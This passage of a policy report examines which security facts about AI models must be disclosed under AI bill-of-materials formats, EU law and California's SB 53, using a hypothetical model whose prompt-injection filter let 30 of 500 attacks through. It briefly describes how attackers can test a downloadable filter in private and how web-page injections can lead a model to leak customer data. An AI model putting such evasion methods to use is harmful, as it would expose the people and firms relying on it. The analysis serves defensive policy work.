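Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, and three items bear directly on security:

- The cybersecurity measures in place.
- The testing procedures and measurements, with test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons".
- The standards that the provider applied. If it didn't apply an official EU standard, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements instead.

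The first item is as brief as the G7's "security controls" element and has no list of examples. But the documentation must also demonstrate that the system complies, in enough detail for an authority to assess it. An entry reading "Encryption, access controls" would satisfy the G7 element but almost certainly not this requirement.

The second item goes further than the AIBOM formats, none of which requires a supplier to include test logs. If Marlow's testers had logged whether the filter was on during the 500 attempts, an authority could find out.

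Small and medium-sized enterprises may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", the next size up. Outside assessors must accept the form. The amendments leave its design to the Commission, and the level of detail on security will depend on that design.

The file might have very few readers. For credit scoring and most other uses on the list, providers assess their own compliance, with no outside assessor. A national authority can ask for the documentation, but if it never does, the signed test reports could stay in the provider's archive for the ten years the Act requires.

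Authorities that do receive the file must protect it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* page, they must respect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it when they no longer need it.

#### What deployers and the public see

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use given to deployers must state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system should therefore learn how well the system did in security tests and, if the result depends on a filter, probably that too. Article 13 does not give the bank a right to a list of controls or to the test report.

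The provider chooses how to express the level. It could report that "30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded with the filter on", which would be useful to the bank. It might instead write that it had tested the system against common attacks and found it resistant, and the bank would need to argue that this statement didn't meet the article's further requirement to be "complete" and "clear".

These instructions can become public. Providers must register most high-risk systems on the Annex III list in an EU database and submit the instructions in electronic form, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page. Most of the database will be open to everyone, according to the Commission's *Article 71* page. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, and systems that are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products don't have to be registered there.

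This is the main way the Act could make security test results public, and it may cause a problem. An unpatched vulnerability is a known circumstance that might affect cybersecurity, so the Act, read literally, would require the provider to describe it in a document that attackers can download. Providers will presumably describe such flaws in general terms or repair them first.

### Information from the model's supplier

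Article 25 requires a written agreement between a firm that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model and that model's supplier. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, breaches of this duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need such an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. In principle, a firm that downloads Marlow-8B to build a credit-scoring system should have an agreement with Marlow, even if the download was free. Marlow may never find out who downloaded its model, so it's unclear how this would work unless the firm contacts Marlow.

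Responsibility can also move between companies. The European Commission's *Article 25* page explains that a company becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the bank started using its help-desk assistant to decide on loans, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to write the technical documentation itself.

Under the amended article, the vendor, as the original provider, would have to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This would give the bank much better information than it had when it bought the product. But the duty doesn't apply if the vendor has clearly stated that its product isn't to be turned into a high-risk system. Many vendors will probably say so, since it takes only one sentence in the terms of sale.

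### General-purpose models

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Models that generate images or video from text can also qualify. A common estimate of a language model's training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Marlow-8B has eight billion parameters, so it would cross the threshold at about 2.1 trillion tokens. Developers often train models of this size on several times that amount, so Marlow-8B is probably general-purpose under the guidelines.

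According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has to write one set of documents for authorities, who receive it on request, and another for firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page lists the minimum contents of the first set. For an ordinary general-purpose model, these include the architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy use, but no security controls. Adversarial training would belong under training methods. Article 53 also mentions the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", which could well include Marlow's injection test, although the annex doesn't ask for attack tests until it reaches the most powerful models.

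The firm that builds a product on the model is entitled to less information. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, the documents it receives must cover matters such as the licence, input formats, training data and versions of relevant software. This information should show which loading library Marlow-8B needs. The annex does not require a list of defences or attack test results.

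Model providers also have a more general duty to give such firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A firm that thought the prompt-injection filter came with the weights could reasonably argue that it didn't understand Marlow-8B's limitations. But Marlow could reply that the filter was never part of the model, and little in the annex supports the firm's argument.

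Margoni and King (2026) see these layers as a balance between transparency and proportionality, in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence. That explains why only authorities receive some of the documents. It explains the gaps in Annex XII less well, since the article already protects trade secrets in what firms receive, and Marlow could state that its filter runs only on its own servers without revealing a trade secret.

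The only document providers must publish is a summary of the training content, which helps copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The summary does not have to cover security.

The Commission can amend both annexes as technology develops without a new law, although Parliament and the member states can still object. It could add a line to Annex XII if it wanted every firm to learn which defences a model includes.

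#### Open-source and fine-tuned models

Marlow might be exempt from both documentation duties. Neither applies to an ordinary general-purpose model if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it freely, and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. A licence that banned commercial use wouldn't qualify. Marlow could probably charge for its hosted service and keep the exemption, provided that people could download the same model free of charge.

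The exemption rests on the assumption that releasing a model openly provides some of the information that documentation would. Anyone can hash the weights or attack the downloaded model, so a few facts can be checked directly. However, the files don't show how Marlow tested the model or which protections exist only in the hosted service. The Hugging Face studies found that suppliers of open models seldom explain such things unprompted.

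Fine-tuning leaves another gap in the documentation rules. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only in some cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a bank's customer calls would normally take far less, so the firm that did it would not have to give anyone model documentation, even though the extra training could have weakened the model's resistance to attack.

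In July 2026, the European Commission opened a complaints channel for firms that don't get the documents they are owed or otherwise believe a model's provider has broken these rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

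### Models with systemic risk

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Marlow-8B would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so it is almost certainly not in this class.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models. *Recital 114* (European Commission) refers to internal or independent external testing, so providers can use their own staff for the adversarial tests.

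The tests are meant to find and reduce systemic risks. A provider might test at length whether its model would help somebody build a biological weapon, but never test whether a web page could trick the model into leaking a bank's customer data. Both are attack tests, but the bank cares mostly about the second.

The duty to protect the model is mainly about theft and leaks. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page mentions securing weights, servers and datasets, and using cyber and physical access controls. It also covers attempts to get around a model's safety measures. For these models, the encrypted storage in Marlow's second fact would be the kind of measure to document.

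#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to several steps for models with systemic risk:

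1. They set a security goal, which names the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including insiders.
2. They put measures in place to meet that goal, such as access controls for stored weights and independent security reviews.
3. They describe the goal, the measures and how one satisfies the other in a report to the AI Office.

This is better than a bare list of controls, because a reader can judge access controls only after knowing whether they are meant to stop a careless employee or a foreign intelligence service. The AI Office gets that information. The public gets a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. (California goes further and makes the largest developers publish a safety framework.)

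The security commitment ends when the provider releases the weights for download, because they no longer need protection from theft. It also doesn't cover models less capable than one already available for download.

The Code's transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose models, apart from exempt open-source ones. Signatories promise to answer a downstream firm's reasonable request for more information about the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. If Marlow had signed, the help-desk vendor could ask whether the filter came with the weights.

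Recital 41 of the 2026 amendments describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has found it adequate, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, which would require an authority to assume that the provider complies until someone shows otherwise.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that requires a bill of materials. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of products with digital elements must draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a commonly used, machine-readable format. SPDX and CycloneDX would both qualify. The Commission may specify the format and contents more precisely.

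The SBOM must cover "at the very least" the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the components it uses directly. CISA's list goes much further, to the dependencies of dependencies. If the help-desk product calls Marlow's loading library directly, the SBOM must list the library. If the product instead uses a larger framework that calls the library, the SBOM could list only the framework, and a search for the vulnerable library would find nothing.

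The SBOM belongs in the product's technical documentation. A market surveillance authority that needs the SBOM to check compliance can obtain it through a reasoned request. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers, but a manufacturer that chooses to share it with users must tell them where to find it.

The rest of the documentation covers defences in more detail, but it is also intended for authorities. It must include an assessment of the product's cybersecurity risks, an explanation of how the manufacturer dealt with them, and reports of the tests used to verify compliance. A vendor that builds a language model into a product could hardly write a credible risk assessment without considering prompt injection.

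#### When a model is part of a product

The Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network and that a company supplies as part of a commercial activity. Whether the Act covers a model depends on how the model reaches the customer.

- If the vendor includes Marlow-8B's weights in software that it sells to the bank, the model is part of the product. The vendor is the manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product, including parts that it didn't write.
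- If the vendor's software relies on a model running on a remote server, the server side is part of the product only if the vendor designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product would lose a function without it. A filter that the vendor runs on its own servers would usually be included. Marlow's general hosted service, which Marlow built for all its customers, probably wouldn't be.
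- If the bank uses the assistant only through a website, with no software product to go with it, the Act probably doesn't apply. Other EU rules cover the security of many online services.
- If Marlow only publishes the weights, the position is less clear. The Act defines software as computer code, which may not include weights. Free and open-source software is also outside the Act unless its supplier is acting commercially. Marlow earns money from a hosted version, which might make the free download commercial too.

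Even a covered product's SBOM might omit the model, as it could under CISA's list, because the manufacturer only has to list hardware and software components. The manufacturer would still have to address the model's risks elsewhere in the documentation.

#### Vulnerabilities

The Act's rules on vulnerabilities give customers and the public more information. Manufacturers must have a policy for handling reports of new weaknesses and give users a contact address, which Marlow doesn't have. After releasing a security update, manufacturers must normally publish information about the vulnerability it fixes, including its severity.

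These duties start in December 2027, except for one that has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. This duty covers older products as well.

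The unpatched flaw in Marlow's loading library would therefore require a report only if somebody was exploiting it. From December 2027, manufacturers generally may not put a product on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability, so the vendor would have to replace the library, repair it, or show that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaw in its product.

A high-risk AI system can fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity covers the necessary level of protection, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments added this rule to the AI Act as well. A manufacturer can then keep one set of technical documentation for both laws.

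### European standards

Neither law gives engineers much detail, so European standards bodies are supposed to supply it. The most relevant standard they have finished is ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI announced in January 2026. It was developed from a UK government code of practice and has 13 principles, covering topics from staff training to the disposal of old models.

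Several of its provisions tell developers what to document or share:

| Information | Strength of the provision |
| --- | --- |
| Hashes of model components supplied to others | Shall |
| An audit trail of the system's design and maintenance plans | Shall |
| A public policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Shall |
| Guardrails, limitations, possible failure modes and sources of training data | Should |
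| Test findings, shared with the organisations that run the system | Should |

For Marlow, this list is closer than Annex XII to what a customer needs. The standard requires the hash, and "guardrails" would be a natural place to explain that the filter runs only in the hosted service. But the standard only recommends disclosing the defences and the test findings, the two items a buyer would most want, so a developer could conform without telling anyone about its injection test.

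The standard is voluntary and isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following one creates a presumption of conformity, which following the Code of Practice does not. Two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a harmonised standard, prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. It covers how to protect a system against the kinds of attack in Article 15.

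Delays to these standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Providers that follow a harmonised standard can list it in the technical documentation. If there is none to follow, they must write more, describing their security solutions in detail and listing any other standards they used, such as ETSI's. An authority might learn more about a particular system from the detailed description.

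### Marlow-8B under EU law

Suppose Marlow uses its model to build a hosted system that assesses loan applicants, and sells it to banks. The system is high-risk, and Marlow is its provider. "Through the database" means that the public can read the same instructions as the banks.

| | Fact | Must a regulator be told, if it asks? | Must the bank be told? | Must the public be told? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
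| 1 | Hash and signature on the weights | Yes, if Marlow relies on them as a security measure | No | No |
| 2 | Encrypted storage, access by role | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Adversarial training | Yes | No, only the level of security that resulted | No |
| 4 | Prompt-injection filter | Yes | Probably, because security would drop without it | Probably, through the database |
| 5 | 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | Yes, with the signed report and logs | Yes, though Marlow can choose how to express it | Yes, in the same form, through the database |
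| 6 | Unpatched vulnerability in the loading library | Probably | Probably, if it affects the system's security | Unclear, because publication could help attackers |

Now suppose Marlow sells no such system and only supplies Marlow-8B as a general-purpose model, under a licence too restrictive for the open-source exemption.

| | Fact | Must a regulator be told, if it asks? | Must a firm building on the model be told? | Must the public be told? |
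| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hash and signature on the weights | No | No | No |
| 2 | Encrypted storage, access by role | No | No | No |
| 3 | Adversarial training | Yes, as a training method | Not specifically | No |
| 4 | Prompt-injection filter | No | Perhaps, if its absence counts as a limitation of the model | No |
| 5 | 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | Probably, as an evaluation result | Perhaps, as a limitation | No |
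| 6 | Unpatched vulnerability in the loading library | No | The library's version, but not the flaw | No |

If Marlow switched to a fully open licence, every answer in the second table would become "no". If the model had systemic risk, the AI Office could also learn about the encrypted storage before the weights were released, and about attack tests aimed at systemic risks. The firm building on the model would gain nothing from either change.

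Neither table covers the bank's help-desk product. It isn't a high-risk system, so the vendor doesn't have to give the bank a tested level of cybersecurity, and the documents about Marlow-8B go to firms that build on the model, which the bank hasn't done. If the vendor sells the assistant as installed software, the Cyber Resilience Act will entitle the bank from December 2027 to a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, instructions for secure use and a warning about significant known risks. The bank would still need to use its contract to find out whether the assistant has a prompt-injection filter.

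## Why security fields stay optional

No format or law requires the help-desk vendor to answer the bank's question about the filter, so the bank has to put the question in a contract. People who write these records, or have to fill them in, give seven reasons for leaving security fields optional. Some will always hold, but each justifies less than it seems to.

| Reason | How long it holds | What it doesn't excuse |
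| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has agreed on words for controls | Until standards mature | Leaving out where a control runs |
| Many controls belong to a deployment, not to the weights | For good, in a record of the weights | A blank record for a hosted service |
| Details could help attackers or reveal trade secrets | For good, as far as the details go | Hiding from customers whether a control exists |
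| Claims are hard to verify, and false ones bring liability | Mostly until testing and auditing mature | Vagueness about facts the supplier already knows |
| Volunteers and small publishers can't bear the cost | For good, for people who earn nothing from a model | Silence from companies that sell products |
| Few customers ask | Until they start asking | Having no answer ready when one does |
| The bodies that write the lists can't bind anyone | For good | Vague definitions |

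### No agreed words for controls

A mandatory field is useful only if two suppliers with the same defence fill it in the same way. Software libraries have names and version numbers, but a "prompt-injection filter" could be a list of banned phrases, a second model that reads every message, or a rule about which tools an agent may use after it opens a web page. If SPDX and CycloneDX required a security-controls field now, suppliers would fill it with free text. That could be worse than leaving the field blank, because readers could mistake the text for adequate disclosure.

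Friedman and Leiserson argue in their June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, that a minimum element needs a clear scope and a definition that everyone understands. They call the G7's "security controls" element open-ended because it has neither. They expect that some elements of this kind will need "considerable ontological or standardization work" to settle what the categories are before organisations can use them consistently.

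They also propose their own foundational list, with 12 fields for datasets and nine for models. It covers names, versions, suppliers, licences, lineage and file integrity, but not security controls. Friedman and Leiserson say that more work is needed to decide where a list of controls should end and how to describe each control so that customers understand it. Marlow could still link to a document about its defences under "supporting model documentation", but the bank's software couldn't read it.

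Their own list suggests they could have been bolder. It includes dataset sensitivity, even though they say no universal scheme for this exists, because they think an extensible list of tags would probably be enough. Controls could start the same way, with tags such as "input filter", "adversarial training" and "encrypted storage". A tag wouldn't show how well a filter works, and suppliers would argue about borderline cases, but the bank could find out which of its 40 suppliers claim to have an input filter.

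Some useful facts take little vocabulary to state. For example, when a customer asks whether the filter comes with the weights, Marlow can answer yes or no, whatever they call the filter.

### Controls that belong to the deployment

Marlow-8B could end up in a thousand products, each with different filters, access rules and monitoring. Whoever writes the record for the weights can't describe all of these, and shouldn't have to. A record that did describe them would be wrong as soon as a vendor switched off a filter.

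Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM can show what a system is made of but not how it behaves at a given moment. Agents make the problem harder because a system may create one for a single task, let it act with someone else's authority, and shut it down when the task is finished. Friedman and Leiserson consider the methods for monitoring such systems too new to require of everyone.

This is probably the best of the seven reasons, and better standards won't remove it. A record of the weights should never have to list every deployed control. But whoever runs a deployment knows what is in it. Marlow runs its hosted service, so it can report the filter in a record for that service, as CycloneDX already allows.

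The weights record can still include a warning that the download doesn't come with the hosted service's filter. The warning stays true even if Marlow later changes or removes the filter.

A contract would work better than any field for assuring the bank that the filter is running today. The bank could require its vendor to keep the filter on and to give notice before changing it.

### Information that could help attackers

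Security specialists debated years ago whether disclosing ordinary SBOMs helps attackers. In testimony reported in ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'*, Jamil Jaffer, who founded a national security institute at George Mason University's law school, said that exposing everything in a product's bill of materials gives adversaries "information about what to go after", although he also saw advantages in disclosure. Chris Hughes, a security adviser and CISA fellow, accepted that there was some truth in comparing SBOMs to a roadmap for attackers.

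The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which led the government's early work on SBOMs, answered the objection in *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (NTIA, 2021). It conceded that attackers can use an SBOM but argued that defenders gain far more. It gave three supporting arguments, some of which apply better than others to descriptions of defences.

- **Attackers don't need the list.** NTIA's example was WannaCry, malicious software that spread indiscriminately, with no advance knowledge of its victims. This carries over fairly well. Someone who hides an injection on a public web page can wait for any model to read it, without knowing which filters are in place.
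- **Attackers can already identify the components.** NTIA pointed out that attackers have tools for this, while a defender who tried the same thing might disrupt the product or break the law. This carries over only in part. Anyone who sends a few suspicious messages to Marlow's service can probably tell that something is blocking them, but not how the filter decides.
- **Licences already require disclosure.** Many software licences oblige firms to name the components they use. Nothing similar applies to defences, so this argument doesn't carry over.

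If Marlow's record named a filter that anyone can download, an attacker could install a copy and try thousands of prompts against it in private. The attacker would then send the real service prompts that had already worked on the copy, so Marlow would have no failed attempts to notice. Knowing a library's name also helps an attacker test attacks in private, but a prompt filter is unusually easy to test because it needs only text.

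So the answer depends on how much detail the record contains.

| What Marlow might disclose | Use to a customer | Use to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter runs only in the hosted service | High, because a firm using the weights must add its own | Low, because a few test messages would reveal much of this |
| 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | Fairly high, if Marlow gives the conditions | Low |
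| The filter's product name and version | Moderate, because the customer can look up known flaws | Possibly high, if the attacker can get a copy |
| The 30 prompts that worked | High for a firm that runs its own tests | High until Marlow fixes the weakness |

An attacker gains little from knowing the success rate, which anyone with an account could estimate in an afternoon. The 30 prompts are much more dangerous, so Marlow would have good reason to withhold them even from most customers.

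NTIA also stressed that an SBOM doesn't have to be public, and the same is fully true of AI model documentation. Marlow could give paying customers details it wouldn't publish on its website, or file them confidentially with a regulator, as EU law allows. The argument that disclosure helps attackers therefore justifies limits on publication, but not a record that leaves customers unsure whether a filter exists.

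### Trade secrets

NTIA compared an SBOM to a list of ingredients, which is different from a recipe. A line saying that Marlow-8B had adversarial training fits this comparison, since competitors know that the technique exists. The training examples and settings are much more like a recipe, and Marlow might have spent months developing them.

Friedman and Leiserson note that the suppliers of many of the largest commercial models treat the origin of their training data as a trade secret, so the fields for it would often be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record the gap as a "known unknown". They think a visible gap could push suppliers to be more open, especially if customers complain about it.

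The same reasoning would support a field for controls. A supplier that wanted to keep its controls secret could mark the entry as withheld under CISA's rule, and the customer would know to ask. Friedman and Leiserson leave controls out because they are hard to define, not because they are secret, so their memo offers little support to a supplier that cites secrecy.

### California's SB 53

California requires the largest AI companies to publish how they approach protecting their unreleased weights. The case for saying nothing would be strongest here, because a thief who copied the weights could keep them permanently.

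The law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish on its website a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Marlow's encrypted storage and role-based access are measures of this kind.

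#### Redactions

A developer may remove information if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This goes further than CISA's rule for SBOMs because readers learn why information is missing, as well as that it is missing.

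The Legislature kept the section on protecting weights public but allowed secrecy elsewhere. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments, the final version instead has them send summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

#### What developers have published

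The largest companies were publishing frameworks before they had to. According to a California Senate press release, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that had made voluntary safety and security commitments, which SB 53 puts into law. In the act, the Legislature calls publication an industry best practice but finds that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient.

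This is good evidence that a developer can describe its security in outline without revealing secrets, but much weaker evidence that it can safely disclose details. The law requires a description of the developer's approach and sets no minimum level of precision, so a few general paragraphs might be enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the proper level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

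A review outside SB 53 shows how much a company may want to remove. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

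A similar arrangement could work for Marlow, although the earlier one concerned research speed rather than security controls. An outside tester could see the 30 successful prompts and publish the success rate, the conditions and a note of what it had left out. Customers would have to trust the tester, but that is still better than relying only on Marlow's word.

#### Models below the threshold

Developers also usually keep secret how much computation they use for training. Anthropic disclosed some of this information on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 doesn't count models trained with so few operations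 as frontier models.

The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 also counts later training, so the total can fairly be compared with its threshold. Identifying the models below the threshold is partly guesswork. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above it and several versions of Claude Opus are probably below it.

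Under SB 53, a company with even one model above the threshold must publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. But the framework only has to cover its frontier models, so it could leave out how the company protects the weights of its other models. In practice, the same servers and access rules may well protect both. The larger gap is for a company that builds a very capable model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, because SB 53 doesn't require it to publish anything.

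Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also said that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively but that the issue had become too important for continued secrecy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That suggests that what a company thinks it must keep secret can change quickly.

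California can correct the threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Training computation is hard for outsiders to verify, since McCandlish says they generally overestimated Anthropic's. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

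These requirements do not help the bank. Marlow-8B almost certainly falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Even for a model above California's threshold, SB 53 would not require the developer to say whether a prompt-injection filter comes with the weights.

### Claims that are hard to verify

Since the bank can't tell thorough adversarial training from an hour's work, Marlow gains little by reporting its training honestly. If a customer later suffers an attack, the claim could also appear in a lawsuit. Marlow's lawyers would reasonably prefer to leave the field blank, and if it were mandatory, they would look for the vaguest true wording.

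Friedman and Leiserson see liability as part of the solution. Under their first proposed step, a supplier would keep its supply-chain data and only attest to having it. Customers couldn't inspect the data, but contract law and the rules against false claims could discourage a supplier from lying. They add that this works only if the requirements are clear enough. It would be almost impossible to prove that "technical controls" was false, but a court could establish whether Marlow ran 500 attempts with the filter on.

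Specific statements can therefore be safer for an honest supplier too. Marlow knows which tests it ran and whether the filter ships with the weights, but it can't guarantee that its model will resist next year's attacks and shouldn't try to.

SB 53 shows how a law can limit the risk. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own frameworks, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, such as engineers who manage storage and can see whether it is encrypted when customers can't.

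Outside checks will take longer. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final act dropped this requirement. California has since passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, with a registry due by January 2029, as de Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

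Until there are many auditors who can test security controls, there is a good case against requiring suppliers to state how effective a control is. Even then, some claims will be hard to verify, because auditors can test only the attacks that people have thought of. Signed evidence can at least show who made a claim and when.

### The cost for volunteers and small publishers

A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend and uploads it for free has no obligation to a bank that later uses it. Running 500 injection attempts, checking the results and writing them up could take longer than the fine-tuning did. If Hugging Face made the results compulsory, the student might upload the model elsewhere, give up, or fill in the field with something meaningless, none of which would make anyone safer.

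Legislators have accepted this argument. In SB 53, the California Legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it adds that their models may need legislation later. Friedman and Leiserson similarly want an AIBOM to contain only data that a supplier can easily obtain, ideally automatically.

But some facts take much more work to document than others. A program can hash the weights in minutes. One sentence can say that no filter is included, and "not tested" takes two words. If the student could give answers like these, most of the burden would disappear, though somebody would still have to explain the questions.

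The duty could also fall on the firm that makes money from the model, much as it does in the payment card industry. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the industry's security standard requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components inside it. The people who wrote those components don't have to do anything. If the help-desk vendor used the student's model, the vendor could run the tests or tell the bank that nobody had run them.

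Volunteers should keep their exemption permanently. But whether a model is free to download is a poor test of who deserves an exemption, because some very large companies also give their models away.

### Few customers ask

A supplier with limited time will answer the questions that customers ask. When SPDX's working group interviewed ten practitioners about what an AIBOM should contain, security didn't emerge as a separate category. Friedman and Leiserson describe the incentives and market signals for adoption as immature. On this view, mandatory security fields would produce paperwork that nobody reads.

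Demand for AIBOMs may be growing. Friedman and Leiserson report that more companies now sell AIBOM tools, and they know of more than one major contractor that claims to make AIBOMs for internal use, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. This is weak evidence of demand for information about security controls, since a contractor could list its models and datasets thoroughly without describing any defences.

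Low demand for security information is a poor guide to how useful it would be. If buyers can't tell a well-defended product from a badly defended one, they won't pay more for the better one, and suppliers have less reason to build it. Buyers might also not ask for the information because they have never seen a good example of it.

A buyer can break this cycle without a complete record. Friedman and Leiserson cite a US law that makes government contractors certify that they don't use hardware components from three particular Chinese companies. The bank could be just as narrow and ask each of its 40 suppliers whether the product has a prompt-injection filter and who operates the filter. If several large banks did this, suppliers would soon have an answer ready.

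### Lists that can't bind anyone

Suppliers could have ignored a "mandatory" label on security fields without consequence, whether it came from the G7 working group or from CISA and its partners, so it was more honest to call the elements voluntary.

However, a list can become binding through contracts that its authors never see. Energy Central's *“Minimum elements”, Bigfoot, and other myths* reports that some security practitioners, including people outside government, began treating the elements of NTIA's 2021 SBOM list as required in every software contract, even though the NTIA document states that it creates no new federal requirements. The article describes this as a mistake, but the episode shows that buyers will use an official list if they have nothing better.

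The SBOM list may also have influenced later rules. Friedman and Leiserson cite an industry tracker with 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations as of June 2026, and credit the shared SBOM definition with helping to shape such rules worldwide.

A voluntary list should therefore define each element as if somebody might enforce it. The G7 group couldn't have made Marlow disclose where its filter runs, but it could have put that question into the "security controls" element for buyers to copy. The maintainers of SPDX and CycloneDX have more power than the G7 group because they decide which files are valid, so they need one of the other reasons to leave a field optional.

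### Friedman and Leiserson's plan

Friedman and Leiserson want agreement on the contents of an AIBOM before governments require one, but they don't want to delay all demands until then. They warn that experts who write a specification no customer has asked for may produce an "academic exercise". They also warn that if governments demand AIBOMs before anyone has defined them, each buyer may invent its own version, and suppliers will probably oppose the whole idea.

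Their plan joins the two efforts:

1. A neutral non-profit brings together developers, buyers, security specialists, standards bodies and officials. One working group writes the minimum elements, which suppliers should be able to record in both SPDX and CycloneDX. Another writes model contract language and a timetable.
2. Meanwhile, government contracts require suppliers to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in their AI systems. A supplier must be able to use it to work out quickly whether a new vulnerability affects the product. It doesn't yet have to hand over an AIBOM.
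3. Once the minimum elements are ready, governments require an AIBOM that contains them.

The memo's draft legislation would give officials 540 days to finish the list and another 180 days to change the purchasing rules. If Congress passed such a law on 1 January 2027, the last deadline would fall in December 2028.

The inventory in the second step would include Marlow's filter, because it is software, so Marlow could find the filter if a customer asked. But Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a vague duty to keep internal records might not be enough to make suppliers collect good data. The third step could still leave out controls, because officials would only have to consider the 21 proposed fields, none of which covers a defence.

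### The case for requiring disclosure sooner

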